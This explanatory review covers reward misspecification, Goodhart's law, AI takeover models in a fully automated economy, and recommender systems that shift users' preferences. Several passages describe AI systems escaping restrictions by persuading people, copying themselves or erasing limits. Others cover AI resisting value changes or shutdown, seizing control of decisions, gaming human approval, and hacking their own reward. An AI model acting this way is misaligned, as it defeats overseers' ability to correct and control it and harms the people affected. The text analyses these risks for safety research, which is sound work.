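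This seems too quick, because the bound depends on the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If one history in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to point to a safe one, however long the histories were. For D to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the primordial term would have to be a decimal with nearly five trillion zeros after the point. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all possible strings of data, since almost all such strings are noise, but it is much less obvious that they are that rare among the worlds an AI with an odd goal would produce. So the claim that the requirement is "prohibitive" depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how seldom any particular one is within reach, and nobody has measured either.

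### Learning about one outcome from another

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an AI that learned that flooding Lisbon was bad would have learned nothing about flooding Porto. Real preferences are not like this, and Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation. It sorts outcomes into cells that the AI knows in advance. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell rather than one exact outcome.

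Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If all the mushrooms in a family grow in the same forests, a note recommending the whole family fails whenever a note recommending one member would.

That is the least favourable case, though. Suppose instead that a cell holds a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, so the multiplier falls from a million to about 1.6, and the bound falls from half a megabyte to about 6 bits. Real cases presumably lie between these two. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" describes an enormous number of histories, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in most circumstances. But the designer would still have to convey what counts as getting hurt, and the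 bound doesn't include that information because Theorem 2 assumes the cells are known.

### What human text adds

Language models may already have many of these cells, because pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text, leaves them with usable notions of injury, theft and consent. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development, but they mention pretraining only as a starting point that developers keep a model close to in later training.

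If a company builds its reward function on a pretrained model, the text that model was trained on counts as part of the designer's message, which the theorem allows. Supplying half a megabyte, or even half a gigabyte, then looks much less difficult.

Two more of the model's assumptions look weaker when the proxy is learned from text. The first is that the designer's message contains no information about the environment except what follows from the true reward. But people write mostly about the world they live in, so a proxy learned from their writing concentrates on situations that can arise. The second is that what is attainable is unrelated to what people want. But human preferences developed in this environment, and people have spent millennia rearranging it to suit themselves, so its current state is some evidence of what they want.

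Still, a pretrained model can be a poor judge, as the cheap one in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments was. There is also the least text about the strange situations that a very capable optimiser might seek out. *On Goodhart's Law* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising a measure backfires depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. A proxy that is accurate for nearly all outcomes but very wrong about a few may work well until an optimiser starts searching for those few.

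### A little optimisation

Theorem 1 also assumes an AI that knows its environment completely and maximises without restraint. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns a more limited one. Let P0 be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The limited AI chooses the mixture P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P0).

The second term penalises the AI for moving away from P0, and λ measures optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the AI behaves exactly like the uninformed mixture. As λ grows, it shifts toward the policies in that mixture that the proxy scores highest.

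According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that budget lets the AI do better on average than V0 at some λ above zero. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. The proof uses the proxy r̂ = η r\* + noise, which is a small multiple of the true reward plus random error. Near λ = 0, the average true value rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the uninformed policies. Suppose there are two such policies, one worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, and nobody knows in advance which is which. The variance is then 0.01, so with η = 0.1, the average starts at 0.5 and at first rises by 0.001 per unit of λ.

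So a small step in the direction of even a very poor proxy can help. The proof does not show how large the step should be or whether the gain is worthwhile, and it constructs a suitable proxy rather than covering every proxy. The abstract's claim that the right amount of constraint "yields valuable outcomes" therefore goes somewhat beyond the proof. Experiments support the general pattern. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) tested a wide range of simulated environments and found that optimising an imperfect proxy past some critical point often lowers true performance.

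Marklund and colleagues interpret the usual restraints (keeping a model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early) as limits on how much the AI learns about its environment. An AI restrained this way may never find the cure for cancer. Developers also usually freeze a model after training, so it does not explicitly maximise any outcome while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a frozen model might still behave as if it did.

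### Asking along the way

The theorems apply only when the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment. Suppose the friend can telephone from the forest. He describes the species he has found, one at a time, and the woman answers yes or no. With one species in a thousand edible, they need about a thousand answers on average instead of 4 million bits, because they skip species that don't grow there.

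Marklund and colleagues propose this kind of continued learning as the alternative to limiting capability. It goes further than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular updates because the AI could also ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn preferences from what it observed. Marklund and colleagues have no theorem showing when this would avert catastrophe.

The telephone helps only if the woman can judge a mushroom from its description and her friend describes it honestly. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that an AI can optimise the feedback itself. An AI that people rate continually is in effect maximising their approval over the long run, and it can win approval it doesn't deserve.

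### Goodhart's law and extinction

Kovarik and colleagues focus mainly on a bolder hypothesis, which they call the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law. It states that if an AI pursued almost any goal specification to the extreme, humanity would die out. They take no position on whether this is true. They call this version weak because it concerns only the limit of optimisation. The level of optimisation that would cause extinction could differ from goal to goal and could lie beyond anything people will ever build, so someone who thinks AI poses little risk could accept the hypothesis.

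The argument for the hypothesis begins with the difficulty of specifying values. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to express in fundamental physical terms, so any specification will be imperfect. An AI with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. People depend on their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption would kill them, and an AI might get rid of them sooner because they would object.

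The last step is the claim that restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that the order doesn't apply to, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of.

Each step is open to dispute. The support cited for the claim about resources is a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to results of this kind and uses that model as one of its two main examples.

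Could a better model settle the matter? Kovarik and colleagues compare it to an argument over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A crude model might be good enough to resolve that, but not one in which the Moon stands still. By the same reasoning, a model that can test the extinction argument has to contain whatever the argument depends on:

- The things people care about cannot be basic ingredients of the model. If the AI simply has one button for "help" and another for "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
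- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be a way around restrictions, such as other agents who respond flexibly, the ability to make copies, safeguards that the AI can physically reach, or features of the world that its designer doesn't know about.

The modellers must also have tried to represent reality with some accuracy. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is near-optimal. Every item on the list makes this harder. Nobody can do it for the real world, which satisfies the whole list. It can be done for small grid worlds and simple decision problems because they leave out most of the list. Experiments are not an easy alternative, since they might require building ever more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific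 methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

If they are right, the lack of a proof that advanced AI would be fatal is only weak evidence that it would be safe. It is also hard to see what would count against the hypothesis, which is a reason not to rely on it too much. They do accept that researchers could split the argument into parts and study each with a manageable model. Theorem 1 fits that approach because it estimates how hard the first step, specifying values, would be.

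Neither that theorem nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model comes close to meeting the full list. The recommender example treats a community's well-being as a number that the AI adjusts directly, and the toy proof uses numbered outcomes that are safe or unsafe by assumption. Both also leave out the governments, companies and economic pressures that, according to Kovarik and colleagues, a restricted AI could work through.

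## An AI planner running a fully automated economy

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an economy that a single AI controls entirely. They ask how people would fare if the AI's objective were sound or flawed in various ways, and how much danger a well-meaning government should accept in return for very fast growth.

### Why output would grow with machines

Producing anything takes physical action and instructions for it. Growiec and Prettner call whatever performs the action hardware, X, and whatever supplies the instructions software, S. Output is Y = F(X, S), and more of one is of little use without more of the other. The model leaves out human muscle, which gives

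Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)).

K is the stock of capital, including computers, and α converts it into physical action. N is the number of people, and h is their average skill. χK is computing power, ψ is the efficiency of its algorithms, and A is the level of technology. Under full automation, human thinking (hN) and computing (ψχK) add together, so enough computing can replace any amount of human thinking.

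Suppose for simplicity that output equals hardware or software, whichever is smaller. Each unit of capital supplies 1 unit of hardware and 0.5 units of software, and people supply 100 more units of software in total. With 1,000 units of capital, software and output are both 600. With 10,000, both are 5,100, of which people contribute about 2%. From there, doubling the capital roughly doubles output, because factories can build more machines and computers.

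If some tasks still needed a person, capping software at 200, output would stay at 200 however many machines were added. Only better technology or more human skill could raise it. In this case, Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year, in line with the past. With full automation, they expect growth to approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. At 30%, an economy doubles in less than three years. They assume that energy and other inputs keep up, but by the same logic, an input that can't be increased, such as land, would become the new bottleneck.

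### Why decisions would pass to AI

Production also depends on management, government and military command, so the economy in this model can't reach such growth rates while people keep those tasks for themselves. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect an AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.

Part of their case is economic and doesn't depend on the AI having goals. An AI that decides faster and better cuts costs, so firms have reason to give it more authority. A firm that keeps a person in charge may lose its market to one that doesn't, and this competitive pressure is perhaps strongest in war.

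The rest depends on assumptions about AI systems' goals. Growiec and Prettner expect training on human feedback to produce systems that pursue reward by any means. They also use the instrumental convergence thesis to conclude that such systems will seek resources and resist being switched off. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues saw the language model Claude resist a change to its values. But Thorstad and Tarsney doubt that the thesis supports such strong predictions, and we can't infer from one experiment how a system running an economy would behave.

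The economic reasons lead to many firms and governments that each rely on AI, not to one planner with one objective. Growiec and Prettner explain how one planner could still emerge: software costs nothing to copy, so a small lead could compound until one system dominates the others. They say only that this may happen. If no system came to dominate, people could still lose influence to many competing systems, but the equations below would not describe how.

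### Five ways to miss the target

With a sound objective, the AI divides output between consumption and new capital so as to maximise

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C − δK.

C is human consumption, u is the utility people get from it, ρ is the rate at which future utility is discounted, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. People survive indefinitely and grow steadily richer, an outcome Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia. They also describe five cases in which it does not occur. The table gives the objective and what happens to humanity in each case, with time measured from the takeover.

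| Failure | What the AI maximises | What happens to people, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, where C† is something people have no use for | They die at once |
| Target too narrow | ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C₁) dt, where people also need C₂ | They die once the AI can produce C₁ without C₂ |
| Target too wide | ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C, C†) dt, where C† is lethal | They die at once or when the AI starts making C† |
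| Neglected side effects | The intended objective, while the extinction risk per year rises as m = m̃C^ε | They die at an unpredictable date, but eventually for certain |
| The planner stops | Any of these, until a date t_stop | They must rebuild without it, and may not manage to |

The indifferent AI is the familiar paperclip maximizer. It bears people no ill will, but it uses all energy and materials to make the good it values, leaving none for the goods people value.

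The narrow target comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on omitted features, with fresh water or oxygen as the good that the objective leaves out. Growiec and Prettner add the point about timing. As long as nobody knows how to provide the listed goods without the unlisted one, people get both. A new technology that separates them can then kill people decades after the takeover, with no change in the AI's objective. (The equation needs some help here. The paper defines total consumption as C₁ + C₂, which would make the two goods perfect substitutes and the omission harmless. People die because the accompanying text makes C₂ essential.)

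The wide target counts something harmful as consumption, such as a bacterium that produces energy but is deadly to humans, or an addictive drug invented after the AI's values became fixed.

In the fourth failure, the AI wants what people want, but growth itself becomes dangerous. It might bring pollution, a greater chance of nuclear war, or a loss of purpose that leaves people alive but permanently powerless. In earlier models with humans in charge, people notice the danger and spend more on safety as they get richer, so the risk rises and then falls. An AI whose values became fixed before anyone saw the danger doesn't make that correction. In one of the two versions that Growiec and Prettner use for their estimates, the yearly risk is m = ε ln C. If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, expected survival is √(π/(2εg)) years. With ε = 0.001, this is about 300 years at 1.75% growth and 72 years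 at 30%.

The equation for this case also has a flaw. It multiplies utility by the chance that humanity is still alive, which would give the AI a reason to slow down, but the argument works only if the AI leaves that factor out.

No separate equation describes the case in which the planner stops working. For example, an AI might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything. By then, people would depend on factories they don't understand or know how to run.

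### Putting the risks together

Growiec and Prettner combine these failures in a formula for the probability of doom, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

- p₁ is the probability that AI able to automate all work arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its objective is wrong from the start, if it takes over.
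- p₄ is the probability that an AI with a sound objective is not corrigible, meaning that it can't adjust that objective when new facts call for it.

If each is 0.5, the two terms are 0.125 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.1875, or about 19%. Very different views of the future can give similar totals, as the next table shows. Its first five columns come from the paper, and the last follows from the same tree of possibilities.

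| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

Growiec and Prettner didn't estimate these inputs but chose them to match overall figures that well-known people in AI have mentioned. They warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people, and as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for them. The formula also assumes that every AI that can't adjust its objective leads to doom, and that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, which excludes accidents and deliberate misuse.

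### How much risk a planner would accept

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, Growiec and Prettner ask how high they could be before a benevolent human planner should refuse to build the AI. The planner's utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ measures aversion to risk. At θ = 1 it becomes ln C, which rises without limit. At θ = 1.5 it is 2 − 2/√C, which never exceeds 2, however rich people become. The table gives the results for a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after the takeover.

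| θ | Does utility have a ceiling? | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | No | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | Yes | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic. With that value, the planner would never accept a yearly risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. Even if the yearly risk levelled off, the planner would accept at most about 0.009%.

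When utility is already close to its ceiling, all the extra wealth that AI could bring adds only about 0.28% to the value of the future. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 is also worth about 0.28% of the total, so the planner would give up at most those years in exchange for the wealth.

How close people are to the utility ceiling depends on the consumption level at which life is worth nothing, which the model sets at C = 1. Reproducing the published figures requires today's consumption to be about 47,000 times that level, which looks more like a yearly amount in dollars than a multiple of bare subsistence. If today's consumption were 50 times subsistence, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%, and an acceptable date of 82 years instead of 196. A planner with bounded utility would still be far more cautious than one with unbounded utility,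 but the case for refusing nearly all risk depends heavily on this choice of scale.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk, assuming that nobody can stop the development of AI. They use θ = 1, which makes the planner relatively tolerant of risk. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever (75% at 50 times subsistence). To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up 25%.

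These sacrifices are less drastic than they sound because the economy grows by 30% a year. Giving up seven-eighths of consumption would return people to the consumption level of about seven years earlier. The calculation supports the claim that safety would be worth a great deal, but it doesn't show how much safety the money would buy. Concluding that the world spends far too little also requires evidence that more research would reduce the risk.

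### An economy that follows prices

Even an AI that cares about people needs a rule for combining their interests. An AI that looked only at total consumption would prefer an economy in which three people consume 40, 1 and 1 units to one in which they consume 10 each, while an AI that cared only about the worst-off person would prefer the equal economy. Growiec and Prettner describe both rules, along with one that also counts the number of people and could therefore favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. They conclude that many people could do badly even under an AI whose goals were broadly right.

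In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) proposes that consumers' purchases determine what an economy with no human workers or managers should make. The economy's objective is consumption weighted by market price, Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount of good i that reaches consumers and pᵢ is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. He compares buying to voting.

He then uses a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that a central planner and a market of competing firms satisfy the same condition. Suppose nature supplies 12 units of steel a day. An engine takes 1 unit of steel, a car takes an engine and 2 more units, and a bicycle takes 1 unit. Consumers pay 30 for a car and 8 for a bicycle. A planner would make 4 cars, worth 120, because 12 bicycles would be worth only 96.

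Consumers buy neither steel nor engines, so these have no market price. But the planner's problem implies a shadow price for each, the value one more unit would add. One more unit of steel makes a third of a car, so its shadow price is 10. An engine's shadow price is also 10. At these prices, a car costs 30 to make and breaks even, while a bicycle costs 10 and loses money. Profit-maximizing firms that knew only these prices would therefore make cars, as the planner would.

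Kantorovich's theorem generalizes this. A plan is optimal, meaning no small change would increase the value of consumption at current prices, if and only if some set of shadow prices makes every active process break even and no idle process profitable. Competition among AI firms then carries out the economy's objective rather than distorting it.

The result has several limits. It covers only small changes, so a plan that satisfies it may be far from the best one, as McAllester points out. It also requires the optimiser to treat prices as given. Suppose people would pay $1 a litre for 100 litres of water but $3 a litre if there were only 50. An AI that maximised total spending would halve the supply to raise spending from $100 to $150. McAllester's condition rules this out because it values the missing litres at the old price, but designers would have to build that restriction in. Finally,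 prices exist only for things that people can buy. If nobody sells clean air, the objective omits it and is again too narrow.

### People with nothing to spend

In the steel example, the cars are worth 120, and so are the 12 units of steel at their shadow price of 10. The two values are equal whenever every process breaks even, and the whole value of consumption then goes to whoever owns the natural resources. If one person owns all the steel, the economy produces what that person wants, and someone who owns nothing and receives nothing has no influence on what is produced.

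McAllester acknowledges that rich buyers get more votes than poor ones, even though poor buyers' needs are more pressing. He suggests prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but sets questions of fairness aside. Full automation makes those questions harder to avoid. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, which would mean wages are no longer the main way of distributing what the economy produces.

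Cheap goods would not solve this by themselves. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good and another in fixed supply. Once people have enough of the automated good, each person's share of access is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of scarce assets. Anyone with neither gets nothing, no matter how cheap production is. Poor households may fall behind well before full automation. In an optimistic case in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), productivity and total consumption rise, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less because their wages suffer and they own too little capital to compensate.

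*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A price-following economy could serve its buyers perfectly, each in proportion to what they spend, but it would be socially aligned only if society accepted those proportions, including giving no weight to people with no income.

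Society may never agree on the right proportions. *Aligned with Whom?* concedes that no general method can turn individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. It therefore proposes only that a system follow the rankings on which people generally agree, such as the view that saving lives is desirable. An economy that let people starve because they had nothing to spend would fail even this weaker test.

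### Enough instead of as much as possible

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose replacing maximising with satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. A surplus in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another. They take their thresholds from the Doughnut, economist Kate Raworth's framework, which sets minimum levels for human needs such as health and education and maximum levels for environmental damage. They argue that AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would take on that goal, and that an AI told to secure enough for everyone would be less likely to treat people as raw material.

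If the floor applies to each person, it directly addresses the problem of people who have no income. The person without steel would count as much as the owner, at least until both had enough.

Thresholds also give the planner less reason to take resources from anything the designers forgot to list, but they don't protect it. In the two-good example, a planner that only has to secure 3 of the 10 units for the listed good can leave 7 for the other, but nothing in its objective prevents it from wasting them. Like Bostrom's agent whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips, it might also keep using resources to become more certain that it has its 3 units. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing involves more than stopping once the minimums are met, but they give no formal rule for what the AI should do then.

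They also suggest that very capable AI could allocate goods by need instead of price, since central planning would no longer be too hard to compute. Kantorovich's theorem suggests that computation was only part of the difficulty. A planner and a market reach the same condition once they have the same prices, and more computing power doesn't determine how much each person's needs should count under either system.

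O'Neill and colleagues combine thresholds with caps on resources, such as limits on data centres' energy use. A cap can work whatever the AI's objective is, if someone can enforce it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, output grows with computing power, so a strict cap would also prevent most of the growth that makes cornucopia attractive. A company that settled for enough might lose its market to one that didn't, which is partly why O'Neill and colleagues want to turn the leading AI companies into non-profits or move their research into an international institution like CERN. A country that adopted a cap on its own might likewise fall behind its rivals.

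## Recommender systems and chatbots that change the people they are scored on

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary person keeps the same utility function whatever the AI does, and so do the consumers in Growiec and Prettner's economy. That assumption fits some of the most widely used AI systems poorly. A video recommender learns from what its users watched last month. What it shows them this month affects what they will want to watch next month, when its developers train it again. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings is in much the same position. (People who rely on such systems may also lose skills, which is a separate kind of change.)

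### Retraining on people the system has changed

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this loop a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's judgement then looks correct in its records.

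In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, but here the distribution D(θ) depends on the model's parameters, θ. Developers release a model, collect the data it helped produce, and choose the next model to have the lowest average error on those data. A model is at a stable point if this retraining returns the same model.

Suppose a recommender shows videos with drama level x, and users' tastes then move to 1 + 0.5x. The developers retrain the system to match those tastes. If the first version shows videos at level 0, tastes move to 1, so the second version shows videos at level 1. Tastes then move to 1.5, and the third version shows videos at level 1.5. The table continues this sequence and shows what happens when tastes respond more strongly.

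| Tastes move to | Successive versions show | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5x | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | approaches 2 |
| 1 + 0.9x | 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 | approaches 10 |
| 1 + x | 0, 1, 2, 3 | never settles |
| 1 + 1.5x | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 | never settles, and grows faster |

In the first row, 2 is an attractor whose basin includes every starting point. But users who saw no drama would have had a taste of 1, and the developers only asked the system to match people's tastes, without ever choosing 2. The objective is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from how users respond. Retraining is also needed to reach 2, because tastes would have stayed at 1 if the developers had never retrained the first version.

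Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is ε = 1, where the data shifts by at most one unit for each unit of change in the model. Below this threshold, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the first row of the table, that factor is 0.5 and the stable point is 2, and the distance to it falls from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

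At or above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge. Real tastes presumably have limits, so they would not grow forever, but they may not settle either. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples has no stable point. It works like a traffic app whose users avoid a road whenever the app forecasts a jam there. The forecast empties the road, so the retrained app forecasts clear traffic, everyone drives there, and the next version forecasts a jam again.

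### Stable points and optimal points

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error after accounting for its effect on the data. In the drama example, the stable point and the optimal point are both 2, because the system matches tastes there without error. The two points can differ when behaviour is partly random.

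Suppose half of a site's users are sports fans. When the site predicts that every user has a 50% chance of clicking on a sports video, fans click 70% of the time and the others 30%. Each percentage point the site adds to its prediction for fans raises their click rate by 0.2 points, perhaps because the site shows them more sport, and each point it subtracts from its prediction for the others lowers their rate by the same amount.

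A prediction of 75% for fans is stable, because it makes their actual rate 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75%. The lowest average squared error, however, comes from predicting 83.3%, although fans then click only 76.7% of the time. The prediction is slightly wrong, but the fans have become more predictable, and the error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. (This is Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one μ/(1 − 2ε), with μ and ε both 0.2 here.)

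A system that accounts for its own influence can therefore have an incentive to make people more predictable, even if its only objective is accuracy. Plain retraining creates no such incentive, though it still changes people. Under some technical conditions, the distance between a stable point and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε, so the distinction matters little when a system has little influence.

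Accuracy alone can't show how much a system has influenced outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape them even when no efficient test could tell its predictions from the true ones.

### Estimating a preference shift in advance

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that, before releasing a recommender, designers estimate how its choices would change what users want. The paper calls these changes induced preference shifts. Systems that plan for long-term engagement have a direct incentive to cause them, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

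They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare that development with "safe shifts", meaning changes they have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural preference shift.

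Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe directly. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Users drifted toward preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, which made them easier to engage there. The table shows scores for the items users chose under three recommenders, measured against different sets of preferences.

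| Preferences used for scoring | Recommender seeking immediate engagement | Recommender seeking long-term engagement | Long-term, with a penalty for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender was best at satisfying users after it had changed them, but its recommendations had about zero value by the standards those users started with. The short-sighted recommender also changed its users, but less.

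Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system to maximise this total, so its high score is unsurprising. The approach also worked when the system trained on the learned model of users instead of the users themselves (15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty), which is more informative. Engagement was about 30% lower with the penalty (5.28, against 7.49). They describe this loss as slight, but it could matter to a company with rivals.

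Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and the same may not be true of real platforms. The study showed that the incentive can matter and that designers could in principle measure its effects. Field experiments are needed to determine how much real feeds change people.

### What experiments on real feeds found

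*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now X. The algorithm selected tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or engage in other ways. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then judged all of the tweets in random order.

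The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average tweet from the 50th percentile for anger to about the 68th. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations each), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). Readers rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (0.06), but they valued its political tweets less (−0.18).

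So the ranking showed people political content that they engaged with but said they didn't want. This is strong evidence that engagement differs from what users say they want, but weaker evidence that the feed changes people, because the audit recorded only reactions to individual tweets at one point in time.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election looked for lasting change. Academic researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms and had no power to censor the findings. Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises three experiments, each lasting three months, with users who had agreed to take part:

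- In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some users got the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. They spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.
- A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut the share of political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news. It had no significant effect on polarisation.
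- The third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics, by about a third according to an interview in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Attitudes again showed no measurable change.

These results count against the view that a feed can quickly remake its users' politics, but they don't show that feeds have no influence. The chronological feed cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, but it raised political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, add that three months may have been too short to see an effect, or that the platforms may already have been around too long. Milli and colleagues point out that a platform's ranking can influence what people write,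 but changing the feed for a sample of users doesn't change what everyone else posts.

A later experiment supports the suggestion that the platforms had already affected their users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and more conservative in their opinions on current issues, while those who switched the other way changed little.

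The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains the asymmetry. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the earlier ranking still affected what they saw. An experiment that only switches a ranking off would miss this kind of effect.

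The shifts in political opinion on X were small. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (PsyPost, 2026) quotes the researchers' estimate of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Party identification did not change. The result covers one platform's algorithm in one year and may not apply to Facebook.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that targeted hostile political posts, a narrower change to feeds than the Meta experiments made. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved posts that had at least four.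 After three days with unchanged feeds, some participants spent a week with these posts far down their feeds, others saw more of them, and two control groups kept their normal feeds.

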